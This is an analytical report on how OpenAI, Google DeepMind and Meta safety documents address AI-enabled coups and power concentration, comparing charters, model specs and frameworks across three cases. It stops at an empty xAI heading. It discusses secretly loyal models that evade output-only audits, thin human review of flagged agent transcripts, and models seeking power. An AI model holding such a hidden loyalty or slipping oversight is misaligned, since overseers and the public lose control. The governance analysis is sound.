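# How OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI handle or omit the risk that AI concentrates power

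## The risk, and the company documents that could cover it

Power concentration, as a risk from artificial intelligence (AI), means that a small group gains so much control over a society that everyone else can no longer check or reverse it. The most abrupt form is an AI-enabled coup, in which advanced AI makes it possible for one person or a small group to seize state power illegitimately. The people best placed to try include presidents, generals and the heads of companies that build AI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All four companies publish documents about the dangers of their models, and OpenAI has promised since 2018 to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". How much protection such a promise offers depends on the kind of document it appears in and on who is trying to take power.

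### Three routes to a coup

Much of the later writing on the subject builds on *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 at Forethought, a research organisation that works on AI strategy. They were writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack, and they made clear that this was far beyond the systems of the time.

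In their simplest scenario, a leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leader could do this openly. In one of their examples, a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. Leaders have legitimate authority and ordinary reasons to want such obedience, even if they don't plan to seize power, so it is hard to refuse them. It is also hard to write rules for a system that should refuse unlawful orders, because the rules must cover how it acts when courts, parliament and president disagree about what the law is.

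A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve one person or group while seeming to work for whoever bought the system. Davidson and his co-authors thought the most likely beneficiary was an executive at a leading AI company, because AI systems can help build their successors. A system with a secret loyalty can pass it on to the next generation. The models an army eventually buys may therefore have inherited the loyalty from a system the army never saw, in which case careful vetting at purchase would come too late.

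Exclusive access requires no special loyalty, only that a few people have much better AI than everybody else. Forethought expects gaps between companies to widen as costs rise and automated research lets a leader pull away, or if a government merges the projects into one. Gaps could also open inside a company if it keeps its most dangerous models from the public, and then from most of its employees, for sound safety reasons, while the chief executive can still demand to use them. Holding a model back, as a cautious company does to reduce the risks from weapons and hacking, can therefore increase the risk from exclusive access.

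These routes can also combine. An executive whose AI workforce obeys without question can order it to plant a secret loyalty in the next model, and if the company is far enough ahead, outside auditors may lack the tools to detect that loyalty.

### Why it matters that a plotter needs fewer helpers

Even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers. In August 2025, on episode 46 of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson explained how much that need has constrained them. He distinguished military coups from executive coups, in which a head of state removes the checks on the office over years, as happened in Venezuela. A military coup depends on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do, an idea he takes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, so a minority of the army can win if the rest don't resist. An executive coup needs a broad coalition, whose members want justifications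 they can accept. Rulers still need cooperation after they take power. Davidson recalled that a military regime in Ghana met such widespread discontent that it handed power back.

If a minority can win, plotters were held back by more than the number of people they needed. Any soldier could refuse and any official could stall, and plotters couldn't be sure how many would. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, adds that societies inherited this friction without anyone designing it. Automation removes it wherever machines replace soldiers and officials.

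The replacement is well under way inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the companies' own figures. In OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents did 5.7 days of work for every human workday. Claude, the model made by rival developer Anthropic, led 26% of that company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and people read about 50. Senior staff still make the major go/no-go decisions.

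Pistillo and colleagues worry about AI agents that slip out of human control, but their numbers are also relevant to the risk of scheming executives. In 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed, partly because it took so much technical work. Agents now do a good deal of that kind of work, and few people watch them. The remaining safeguard is sign-off by senior people, which is of little use if they are the plotters.

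### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar has also described a slower process in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and updated in December 2025. The profile covers economic forces and damage to people's ability to understand what is going on, alongside deliberate power grabs. Governments today need productive, tax-paying citizens. If AI companies came to supply most public revenue, officials would lose a selfish reason to look after everyone else. Meanwhile, people who could not keep up with the pace of change would rely on AI advisers whose advice might favour the companies that built them.

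In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded on 18 December 2025, she described how this might look in the United States. In her scenario, elections continue and no institutions are abolished. But parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems, voters without jobs pick whoever offers the best handouts, and a small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

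*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) offers a test that applies whether power concentrates quickly or slowly. AI must enable an actor to acquire power, the actor must use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A coup that collapses after a month fails the test because it never becomes entrenched, but a lead in AI that becomes entrenched over fifteen years could pass.

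It is unclear whether any of this will happen. Hadshar lists reasons to doubt it: automating AI research may not give anyone a lasting lead, people who hold power now (including voters) will defend it, and a would-be autocrat may not trust an AI system that could act against its owner. She also reported, in the forum post *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, that among specialists who mainly fear a deliberate power grab, some worry most about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state.

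This difference in speed affects how a company can write policy on the risk. A company can treat a coup as an event and assess whether its next model would make one easier. Gradual concentration is harder to assess this way because it results from many decisions, most of them lawful, by many firms and governments, and no single release causes it.

### What each kind of document can bind

A charter commits a company, at least in word, to a purpose and to limits on what it will do, so it applies directly to the ambitions of the company's leaders. But these commitments are so general that they include no test of whether the company has kept them. Someone has to turn them into rules, and that job tends to fall to the leaders whose conduct is in question.

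A model specification describes how a company's models should behave, and the company trains them to follow it. The specification constrains the models to the extent that this training works, but does much less to constrain people inside the company. Technical staff can retrain a model to behave differently, and Forethought pointed out that employees already had access to versions with few guardrails.

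A safety framework governs a company's decisions about developing and releasing models. The company names severe risks, sets capability thresholds for them and commits to safeguards once a model crosses one. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, and these frameworks mainly address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour.

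The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, has set out three criteria for risks that suit this treatment. The model should add danger beyond what existing tools allow. There should be a credible path to severe, large-scale harm, which the Forum defines as harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The harm should also strike quickly or be impossible to undo. The loss of self-government fits the description "impossible to undo" fairly well, but it has no obvious measure in casualties or dollars.

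A research agenda sets out what a company's staff will study. Researchers can study a danger long before anyone knows how to measure it, and their methods may later become part of a safety framework. Until then, the agenda doesn't require anyone to hold back a model.

Forethought ranks rules from statutes, which are hard to establish and remove, to internal company policies, which are easier to establish and remove. Charters, specifications, frameworks and agendas are not laws, and the company that wrote them can usually rewrite them, so they are closer to internal policies.

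Safety frameworks do show what a company does when it builds procedure around a danger, and their common parts yield a definition. A company gives a risk formal treatment when it names the risk and attaches four things to it:

- a threat model, meaning an account of who could do what with the AI system and how harm would follow;
- a threshold or test that shows when the danger has arrived;
- safeguards that the company must then have in place;
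- a person or body that decides whether those safeguards are good enough.

For biological weapons, for example, analysts describe how someone with little training might use a model, and testers check whether the model has the relevant skill. The company adds protections if it does, and a named officer or committee then decides whether to release the model. Naming who decides is part of accountability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists accountability, with both internal and external oversight, among the features that published policies share.

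A rule can do good without meeting this definition. For example, one line in a model specification may stop many bad requests. Formal treatment also requires somebody to look for the danger and gives them the authority to act if they find it.

### Three cases

The same document can work well against one kind of plotter and hardly at all against another. The three cases below illustrate this. They differ in who is acting and whether the actor hides it.

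In case A, an outside customer asks a public model to help plan a coup. A model specification suits this case best, because the company, not the customer, controls the model, and anyone can test the rule by asking the model for such help. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to such a test. It put requests for help with gaining or removing power to 24 American and Chinese models. The models refused 23.6% of requests in which the user would take power from somebody else. The refusal rate was 13.8% when an individual would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would.

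Those figures are only suggestive. The requests specified no method and covered offices, markets and fiction as well as government, so helping may often have been the right response. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The results do show that models already treat taking power from a society as more objectionable than taking it from a person, but still help more often than not. A real plot would be harder to spot, because parts of it would resemble ordinary lobbying and the pattern might emerge only over many conversations.

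In case B, an insider secretly gives a model a hidden loyalty. The specification offers little protection here, because the insider has made the model depart from it while appearing to comply. The safeguards have to be controls on who can alter the training and audits of the finished model. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, report that people can already train such loyalties into openly downloadable models in forms that an auditor who sees only the model's answers would miss. They also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behavior alone does not prove a secret loyalty, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines as deliberately caused and undisclosed.

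In case C, a company's leadership or a government openly directs an obedient model to entrench its own position. An auditor would find no hidden disposition, and the model may be following its specification exactly. Kwon and colleagues suggest that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties a company has written down. That is reasonable while the public can read the specification and still has some leverage over the people who wrote it, but a gradual concentration of power would reduce that leverage.

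Requiring the model to obey the law may not be enough either. Davidson thinks current American law might allow the military to program robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief. A charter binds only the company, although a contract with a government customer could bind both. With exclusive access, the company may never release the model, so a framework that applies only at release would not cover it. A framework that covers internal use still has to name a decision-maker, who in case C may be the person giving the orders.

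## OpenAI: the Charter pledge, the Model Spec and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI made its most direct promise about power concentration in its 2018 Charter. It commits to use any influence it gains over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

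### What the Charter clause covers

OpenAI has "influence" over deployment when it releases a model, signs a government contract, chooses which customers get access or lobbies for a law. But "deployment" arguably doesn't cover a chief executive who uses an unreleased model for private ends. The words about concentrating power partly fill that gap, because they apply to "uses" of AI, and a company that builds a model and then uses it has surely enabled that use. On this reading, the clause covers OpenAI's own leaders as well as its customers.

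The weak point of the Charter's pledge is that OpenAI doesn't define "unduly". Allowing some concentration of power is reasonable, since any successful company gains power and voters give governments a good deal of it. But without a definition, the limit could be a monopoly, a military advantage or only the irreversible disempowerment of a majority that Stead and Hobbs describe. Under the last of these, a company could gain a great deal of power without breaking the pledge.

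The clause on power has no trigger, though OpenAI could have included at least a rough one, as it did for another promise in the same document. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

The Charter also has no enforcer. In it, OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. The Charter doesn't specify who would investigate a conflict or what would happen to a person who had one.

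### Altman's 2026 principles

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (2026), a new statement of what the company stands for. He describes one possible future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and hold power through it, and another in which people hold power in a decentralised way. The first of his five principles, democratisation, is a promise to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few".

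Altman is clearer than the Charter about who "the few" might be, since he includes companies like his own, but he is less clear about what OpenAI must not do. The Charter clause limits what the company may enable, whereas Altman talks about resisting a tendency of the technology, which could mean many things.

Altman's remedies are to give everyone access to AI and to have key decisions about it made democratically, "not just made by AI labs". Broad access addresses the danger of exclusive access, but it does little about secret loyalties, because a model that secretly serves one person becomes more useful to that person as more people rely on it. It also does little about a president who replaces officials with obedient AI systems, since citizens who can use the same model still don't command the army. Altman doesn't name any decision that OpenAI would hand over to a democratic process,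 or describe what that process would be.

He also acknowledges that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some "empowerment" for more "resilience", which could mean restricting access to protect society from dangerous capabilities.

The Charter's standing is now unclear. Altman doesn't mention it, although he promises transparency about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. In its public policy agenda of 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the five new principles guide its work. The Charter was still on the company's website that month, so OpenAI had not openly withdrawn it. But Altman's text has no equivalent of the Charter's promise to stop competing with a project that is ahead. He expects only that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other developers on serious problems before going further.

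### Commitments and instructions in the Model Spec

OpenAI is more specific in its Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI said a core reason for having one is that control of AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few".

The Spec has an overview, written mainly for human readers, that sets out goals and company commitments. The rest instructs the model. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) placed its "red-line principles" in the overview and applied them to all deployments of its models. The first is that nobody should use the models to facilitate severe harms, including genocide, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, persecution and mass surveillance. Another is that humanity should control how AI is used, and that OpenAI will not allow uses such as manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes".

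The red lines don't mention coups, the seizure of power or democratic institutions such as courts and parliaments. They do cover some of what a junta does. Cancelling elections certainly erodes participation in civic processes, and a junta that wants to last will probably turn to surveillance and persecution. The omission matters more for less dramatic routes to power. If a leader fills the civil service with AI agents that obey only the leader, citizens can still vote, petition and protest. But officials can no longer refuse an order, and that ability is hard to describe as civic participation.

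The Model Spec gives instructions to the model five levels of authority. Root-level rules, the highest, come only from the Spec, and no system, developer or user message can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by developer instructions, user instructions, and guidelines that a model can set aside when the context suggests it should. OpenAI describes the root rules as mostly prohibitions on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine this chain of command.

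Planning a coup is normally illegal, so a model that follows the root rules should refuse to help, whatever an app's developer has told it. This reasoning doesn't cover lawful steps towards entrenchment. A governing party that wants help redrawing electoral districts in its own favour, for example, may be asking for something legal. Subject to the root rules, OpenAI "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to the system level, developers and users.

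OpenAI revised the Spec several times in the following year. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that dealt largely with teenagers and with false premises in users' questions. A much larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. OpenAI's description of the root level now puts more emphasis on privacy and on breaking the law.

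Two of the additions he describes are relevant to power. Under the first, models should actively support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and should flag evidence that someone or something has compromised that oversight. Under the second, they should not decide privately "what future society should choose", because that would replace human judgement with their own. Flagging problems could expose a plotter who had bypassed colleagues. But a model that accepts correction accepts it from whoever is able to correct it, which at an AI company is ultimately the leadership.

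OpenAI wrote the red lines as promises about what it will allow, so they bind the company itself, at least on paper. For products it sells directly to the public, such as ChatGPT, it also commits to letting people see the important rules behind a model's behaviour and to not letting customisation override anything above the guideline level. A hidden system message telling ChatGPT to favour one politician would break the commitment to let people see the important rules. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to make the same commitments but doesn't require it.

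No outside party holds the company to any of this. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them.

### The Preparedness Framework and its five criteria

OpenAI formally addresses risks in its *Preparedness Framework*. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, gives a threat model, thresholds, safeguards and a decision-maker for each of three Tracked Categories, the capabilities that OpenAI measures at each covered deployment. These are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, at which OpenAI must have certain safeguards in place, and a Critical threshold, at which it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

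Following these rules can delay training and take substantial computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was the first model it rated Critical.

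The Preparedness Framework has no such category for power concentration. A capability gets one only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. Several of these depend on OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The following hypothetical example shows where a coup would fail to meet the criteria. A president has obedient AI agents run the ministries and security services, then permanently suspends the legislature. Nobody dies and the economy keeps growing. The verdicts in the right-hand column are an analysis of the wording, not OpenAI's assessment.

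| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | The bloodless coup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Passes only if losing self-government counts as the harm |
| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that leads to severe harm | Fails as worded |
| Net new | An outcome that tools from 2021 could not produce at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | Passes if AI replaces people whose cooperation the president would have needed |
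| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Passes if the president's hold on power becomes entrenched |

The risk of a coup is hard to measure because it depends on things outside the model. As Davidson pointed out, soldiers act on what they expect other soldiers to do, and no test of a model reveals that. Testers could still measure some of the capabilities that would contribute to a coup, such as whether a model can do the work of a ministry without supervision, or can plant a loyalty in its successor that auditors miss. OpenAI already accepts similarly indirect evidence for self-improvement, where a model reaches the High threshold if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

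Difficulty measuring a risk wouldn't by itself keep it out of the framework, because OpenAI has a second list, the Research Categories, for capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria but deserve study. It contains long-range autonomy, sandbagging (a model performing differently in tests than in real use), autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI commits to develop threat models and better tests for these areas, some of which are on the list because it can't yet measure them rigorously. But a Research Category must also have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm, so the bloodless coup doesn't qualify for this list either.

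OpenAI's definition of harm therefore excludes peaceful coups, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI leaves out coups altogether. The severity criterion requires only one plausible threat model that ends in severe harm, and coups can lead to massacres, civil wars and economic collapse. OpenAI could build its threat model around a violent coup without changing the definition. Any resulting tests and safeguards would probably help against peaceful coups too, since plotters would need many of the same capabilities for both.

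The self-improvement category comes closest to addressing concentration of power. One sign of the Critical threshold is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Such acceleration could produce the runaway lead that Forethought fears, but OpenAI's concern in this category is that its oversight could fail to keep up and that humans could lose control of the AI system. The threat model doesn't cover who would own the resulting lead. The required halt might still slow down a company seeking power, but only until it had specified safeguards against loss of control.

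### Persuasion leaves one framework and manipulation enters another

OpenAI used to track persuasion too, but removed it in version 2 of the framework. It said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion risks don't fit the framework's criteria, which rest on its specific definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would handle these risks through the Model Spec's ban on manipulating political views, its policies against using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also said it would support laws and technical standards for showing where online content comes from.

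The first reason has some merit, because a test run before release reveals little about how propaganda will spread once millions of people have the model. But the same could be true of many political harms, and under the revised framework OpenAI no longer had to measure persuasion before each covered deployment or meet a threshold for it. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune (2025) in response to the revision that OpenAI was signalling that nothing it says about AI safety is "carved in stone".

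Thirteen months later, a related risk appeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. This framework uses a much lower bar for harm, which includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May 2026, the company said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

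One of the new document's four risk categories, harmful manipulation, covers influence operations, election interference and coordinated campaigns to "manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes". This is the closest OpenAI comes in either framework to naming an attack on democracy. OpenAI describes three tiers of rising capability, with examples of each, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

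Even a finished set of tiers would cover only part of the problem. Harmful manipulation would cover a plotter who deceives voters at scale, but one who commands an obedient AI workforce doesn't need to deceive voters. Loss of control wouldn't cover that second plotter either, because OpenAI defines it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and here the model does exactly as it is told.

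### How the three cases fare

OpenAI is best prepared for case A, in which a customer asks a public model to help plan a coup. The root rule against breaking the law should produce a refusal, and the red lines give the company grounds to act against the customer. But no Tracked Category covers coups, so nobody at OpenAI is obliged to check before a release whether the model refuses, or whether it still refuses when a user splits the plan into innocent-looking pieces.

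The Preparedness Framework does more about case B, in which an insider gives a model a hidden loyalty, than its list of categories suggests. OpenAI recognises that a model may cause severe harm because of "subversion by an adversary". For models with High capability, it requires security controls against internal as well as external adversaries, including strict limits on access and a formal process for authorising and testing changes. Several people should approve changes to critical infrastructure. The monitoring OpenAI expanded in August 2026 looks for unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards, which might catch an employee tampering with a training run. None of these measures tests for secret loyalties, and they would do more to stop one employee than a group of senior staff who can approve each other's changes.

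OpenAI's rules are weakest in Case C, in which leaders openly direct an obedient model to entrench their power. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each covered model and recommends what to do, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The same person appoints the group's members and chair, and has the final say on changes to the framework, including any new category.

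The board of directors is the check on that person. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision if it learns of the problem. Employees can help, since any of them may report a suspected violation of the framework and ask for a summary of test results. However, a chief executive who used a model to gain lasting control over a government without causing mass casualties or enormous economic damage would not necessarily have violated the framework.

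## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: what their risk lists cover and leave out

OpenAI decides which risks belong in its Preparedness Framework largely by how much damage they could do. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, sorts risks by who, if anyone, intends the harm. It uses the developer's intent as the standard, which works poorly when the developer's own leaders are trying to take power.

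### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out this scheme in April 2025. They describe four areas of risk:

- Misuse occurs when a user deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses one to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment occurs when the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend, for example by giving its overseers a convincing answer that it knows is wrong.
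- Mistakes are cases where the system doesn't know that its outputs will cause harm. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because nobody told it the line needed maintenance.
- Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

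The areas reflect the defence each problem needs. A malicious user and a malicious model call for different precautions, even if both try to release the same virus. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering should make severe accidents unlikely.

They give other reasons for setting structural risks aside. The category is much bigger, and each risk in it often needs its own approach. Many also require new norms or institutions, which makes them much harder for an AI developer to address. Deciding what would count as a solution may even require political debate.

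Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work, which they expect to help with structural risks too. For example, if developers learn to train models towards any chosen target, regulators could hold models to standards that are hard to write down precisely.

Shah and colleagues bring up power in two places. One is their discussion of structural risks, where they say that AI enables unprecedented surveillance and could lock in dictatorships. They also mention growing inequality, which makes a democracy harder to run, and AI systems gradually taking over political and economic responsibilities. They say these problems may or may not count as severe harm.

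The other passage is in their discussion of misuse, which they do try to prevent. They write that AI "may concentrate power in the hands of individuals who control it", because automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people's help. This is very close to Davidson's argument about coups. But their summary of the main misuse risks covers persuasion, cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangerous research. They do say that political persuasion could destabilise democracies, but the summary leaves out power gained through automation.

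Their definition of severe harm does not rule out a coup. It covers incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Human extinction counts as severe and fatal car crashes do not. They say society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms between those extremes count. A coup without deaths or economic damage could therefore meet this definition, although it fails OpenAI's severity test as worded.

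### The three cases under these definitions

What follows is an analysis of the definitions. Google DeepMind has not sorted these cases itself.

Case A, in which an outside customer asks a public model to help plan a coup, is plain misuse. The defences include training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations and limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Shah and colleagues also want testers to consider attackers who break a harmful request into many harmless-looking ones, which a careful plotter would probably do. But these defences depend on someone first working out which capabilities are dangerous and how an attacker would use them. If nobody does that for coups, testers won't check whether a model can help with one.

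In case B, an employee secretly gives a model a hidden loyalty. The definition of misuse includes modifying a system, so it covers an employee who does this against the company's wishes. The resulting model would probably also count as misaligned, since Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment includes harm from bad training data or a bad reward signal. They propose giving people access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) only when they need it, and having a dedicated team monitor how they use that access. Another group would try to prove that the finished model isn't aligned. These measures help against a lone employee. But if senior leaders order the loyalty, the model is doing what the developer intends, and neither definition clearly applies.

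Case C, in which leaders openly direct an obedient model to entrench their own power, fits none of the four risk areas well. It isn't misuse if the developer's leaders approve of it, it isn't misalignment if the model does what they want, and it isn't a mistake. Structural risk is the only area left, but Shah and colleagues reserve it for harms that no human or AI intends, and the leaders intend this one. Changing one leader's behaviour might also have prevented it.

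If a government customer, such as a president, uses a model in a plot to take power, that counts as misuse if the developer forbids that use, but not if the developer supports the plan. Slow concentration of power that nobody planned is easier to classify, because it is a structural risk and therefore out of scope.

Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas can overlap and don't cover every risk. The gap is still awkward, because their methods for stopping misuse rely on a trustworthy developer to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, and in case C the developer already has those capabilities.

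### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind applies its approach to misuse through its safety framework. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is the newest listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* page. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that it is the only update the company published without a press release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also covers misalignment and the automation of AI research. For most of these, the company defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The framework doesn't quantify severe harm or mention coups, elections or democracy.

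Harmful manipulation is the most political item on the list. Google DeepMind (2025) added it in version 3.0, on 22 September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough that severe harm could reasonably be expected. Asked about this risk, a Google representative said the company was tracking the capability and had developed new tests, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

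Google DeepMind (2026) described its testing method in March. Researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to one of three conditions: no AI, AI with explicit steering, or AI with non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and look at what participants do. Such experiments can show before a release whether a model changes people's minds, but they reveal less about its effects when millions of people use it during an election.

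The company still calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends against very costly security for such models, partly because the harm would unfold slowly and society could defend itself. That argument is reasonable for ordinary propaganda, but weaker if the manipulation targets the courts, press or voters who would have to do the defending.

The thresholds for AI research come closer to covering the danger of exclusive access. A model reaches the lower threshold when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind says these capabilities could worsen structural risks, which Shah and colleagues set aside, as well as misuse and misalignment.

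The company warns that, at the higher level, anyone with unrestricted access to the model and enough computing power might quickly develop much more powerful systems. This could be catastrophic if nobody could defend against "potentially superhuman AI systems wielded by threat actors". Google proposes exceptional security to prevent theft of the model. But Google would already have the model and the computing power, so the same reasoning implies that its leaders, or a government working with them, could gain a decisive advantage that security against theft wouldn't prevent.

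Google DeepMind's rules about insiders matter for case B. The company considers baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insiders who might misuse the capabilities on its misuse list. The security level it recommends for those capabilities may also include dedicated insider-risk teams and reviews of training data for signs of tampering. These reviews are among the few measures in any of these frameworks that might catch someone planting a secret loyalty in a model.

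In case C, much depends on whether Google releases the model, because it requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. For models that cross its thresholds for AI research or misalignment, Google also reviews high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research or building internal security systems. A chief executive who used an unreleased model to plan a political takeover might therefore trigger no review. If there were a review, an "appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't identify, would decide whether the risk was acceptable.

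### Meta's two frameworks

Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025. On 7 April 2026 it replaced this with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control to the existing categories of cybersecurity and of chemical and biological risks.

In 2025 Meta's prescribed response to a critical risk was "Stop", and its response to a high risk was "Do not release". The revision lets Meta continue in both cases if it has safeguards that reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. But more models will probably reach the high threshold, because a model now qualifies if it would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, not only if it would "uniquely enable" one.

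Meta chooses risks by four criteria that closely match OpenAI's, but it has no separate criterion for measurability. In place of OpenAI's severity test, it asks for a "catastrophic" outcome, which it defines as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, with no minimum for deaths or financial damage. A bloodless coup could meet that definition, but it would have more difficulty meeting the plausibility criterion, because Meta wants a causal pathway that its testers can simulate. Testers could hardly simulate the fall of a government, but they could simulate some of the steps toward it, such as running a ministry with AI agents.

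Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may fail its test because they unfold gradually or people can partly undo them, and says it handles these through other safety processes. Slow power concentration seems a natural example, although the test's wording could still cover it. A harm only has to be immediate or irremediable, and power that nobody can take back is irremediable however slowly it accumulated.

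Meta doesn't discuss coups or democracy in the framework, and it has no category for political manipulation, which is surprising for the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Its closest scenario concerns scams, and one warning sign is an AI system that can create and run tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts while evading detection. The social media accounts would be just as useful for a political influence campaign, but the outcome Meta wants to prevent in this scenario is mass casualties or significant financial loss.

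Meta also promises to publish a model spec for its frontier models that includes a "lack of coercive power-seeking behavior", and to test whether the models comply. As described, this commitment concerns a model seeking power for itself. It would help with case A only if Meta also told the model not to seek power on a user's behalf.

The other passage is in a list of emerging risks that Meta thinks it can't yet test rigorously. One of them is physical autonomy, such as a person sending a swarm of drones to kill people or destroy infrastructure with no further human involvement. A possible early test is whether a model, in a simulation, can fly a drone from down the street and land it on a particular piece of furniture in a house. The list doesn't include power concentration, but Meta could use the same tests in a threat model for coups, because someone planning a coup with robots in place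 of soldiers would need similar skills.

Meta is more specific than Google about who makes the decisions. The Chief AI Officer oversees the process, a Director of Alignment and Risk carries it out, and the board of directors provides oversight. Meta also says it will regularly assess catastrophic risks from its internal use of models and, "as appropriate", give the authorities a summary. For case B, it promises to protect model weights from tampering by insiders as well as outsiders.

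Meta was still developing a protocol under which employees should be able to report violations confidentially or anonymously, with protection from retaliation. But all reports will ultimately go to Meta's internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, and in case C an employee might be reporting one of those officers.

### xAI's framework

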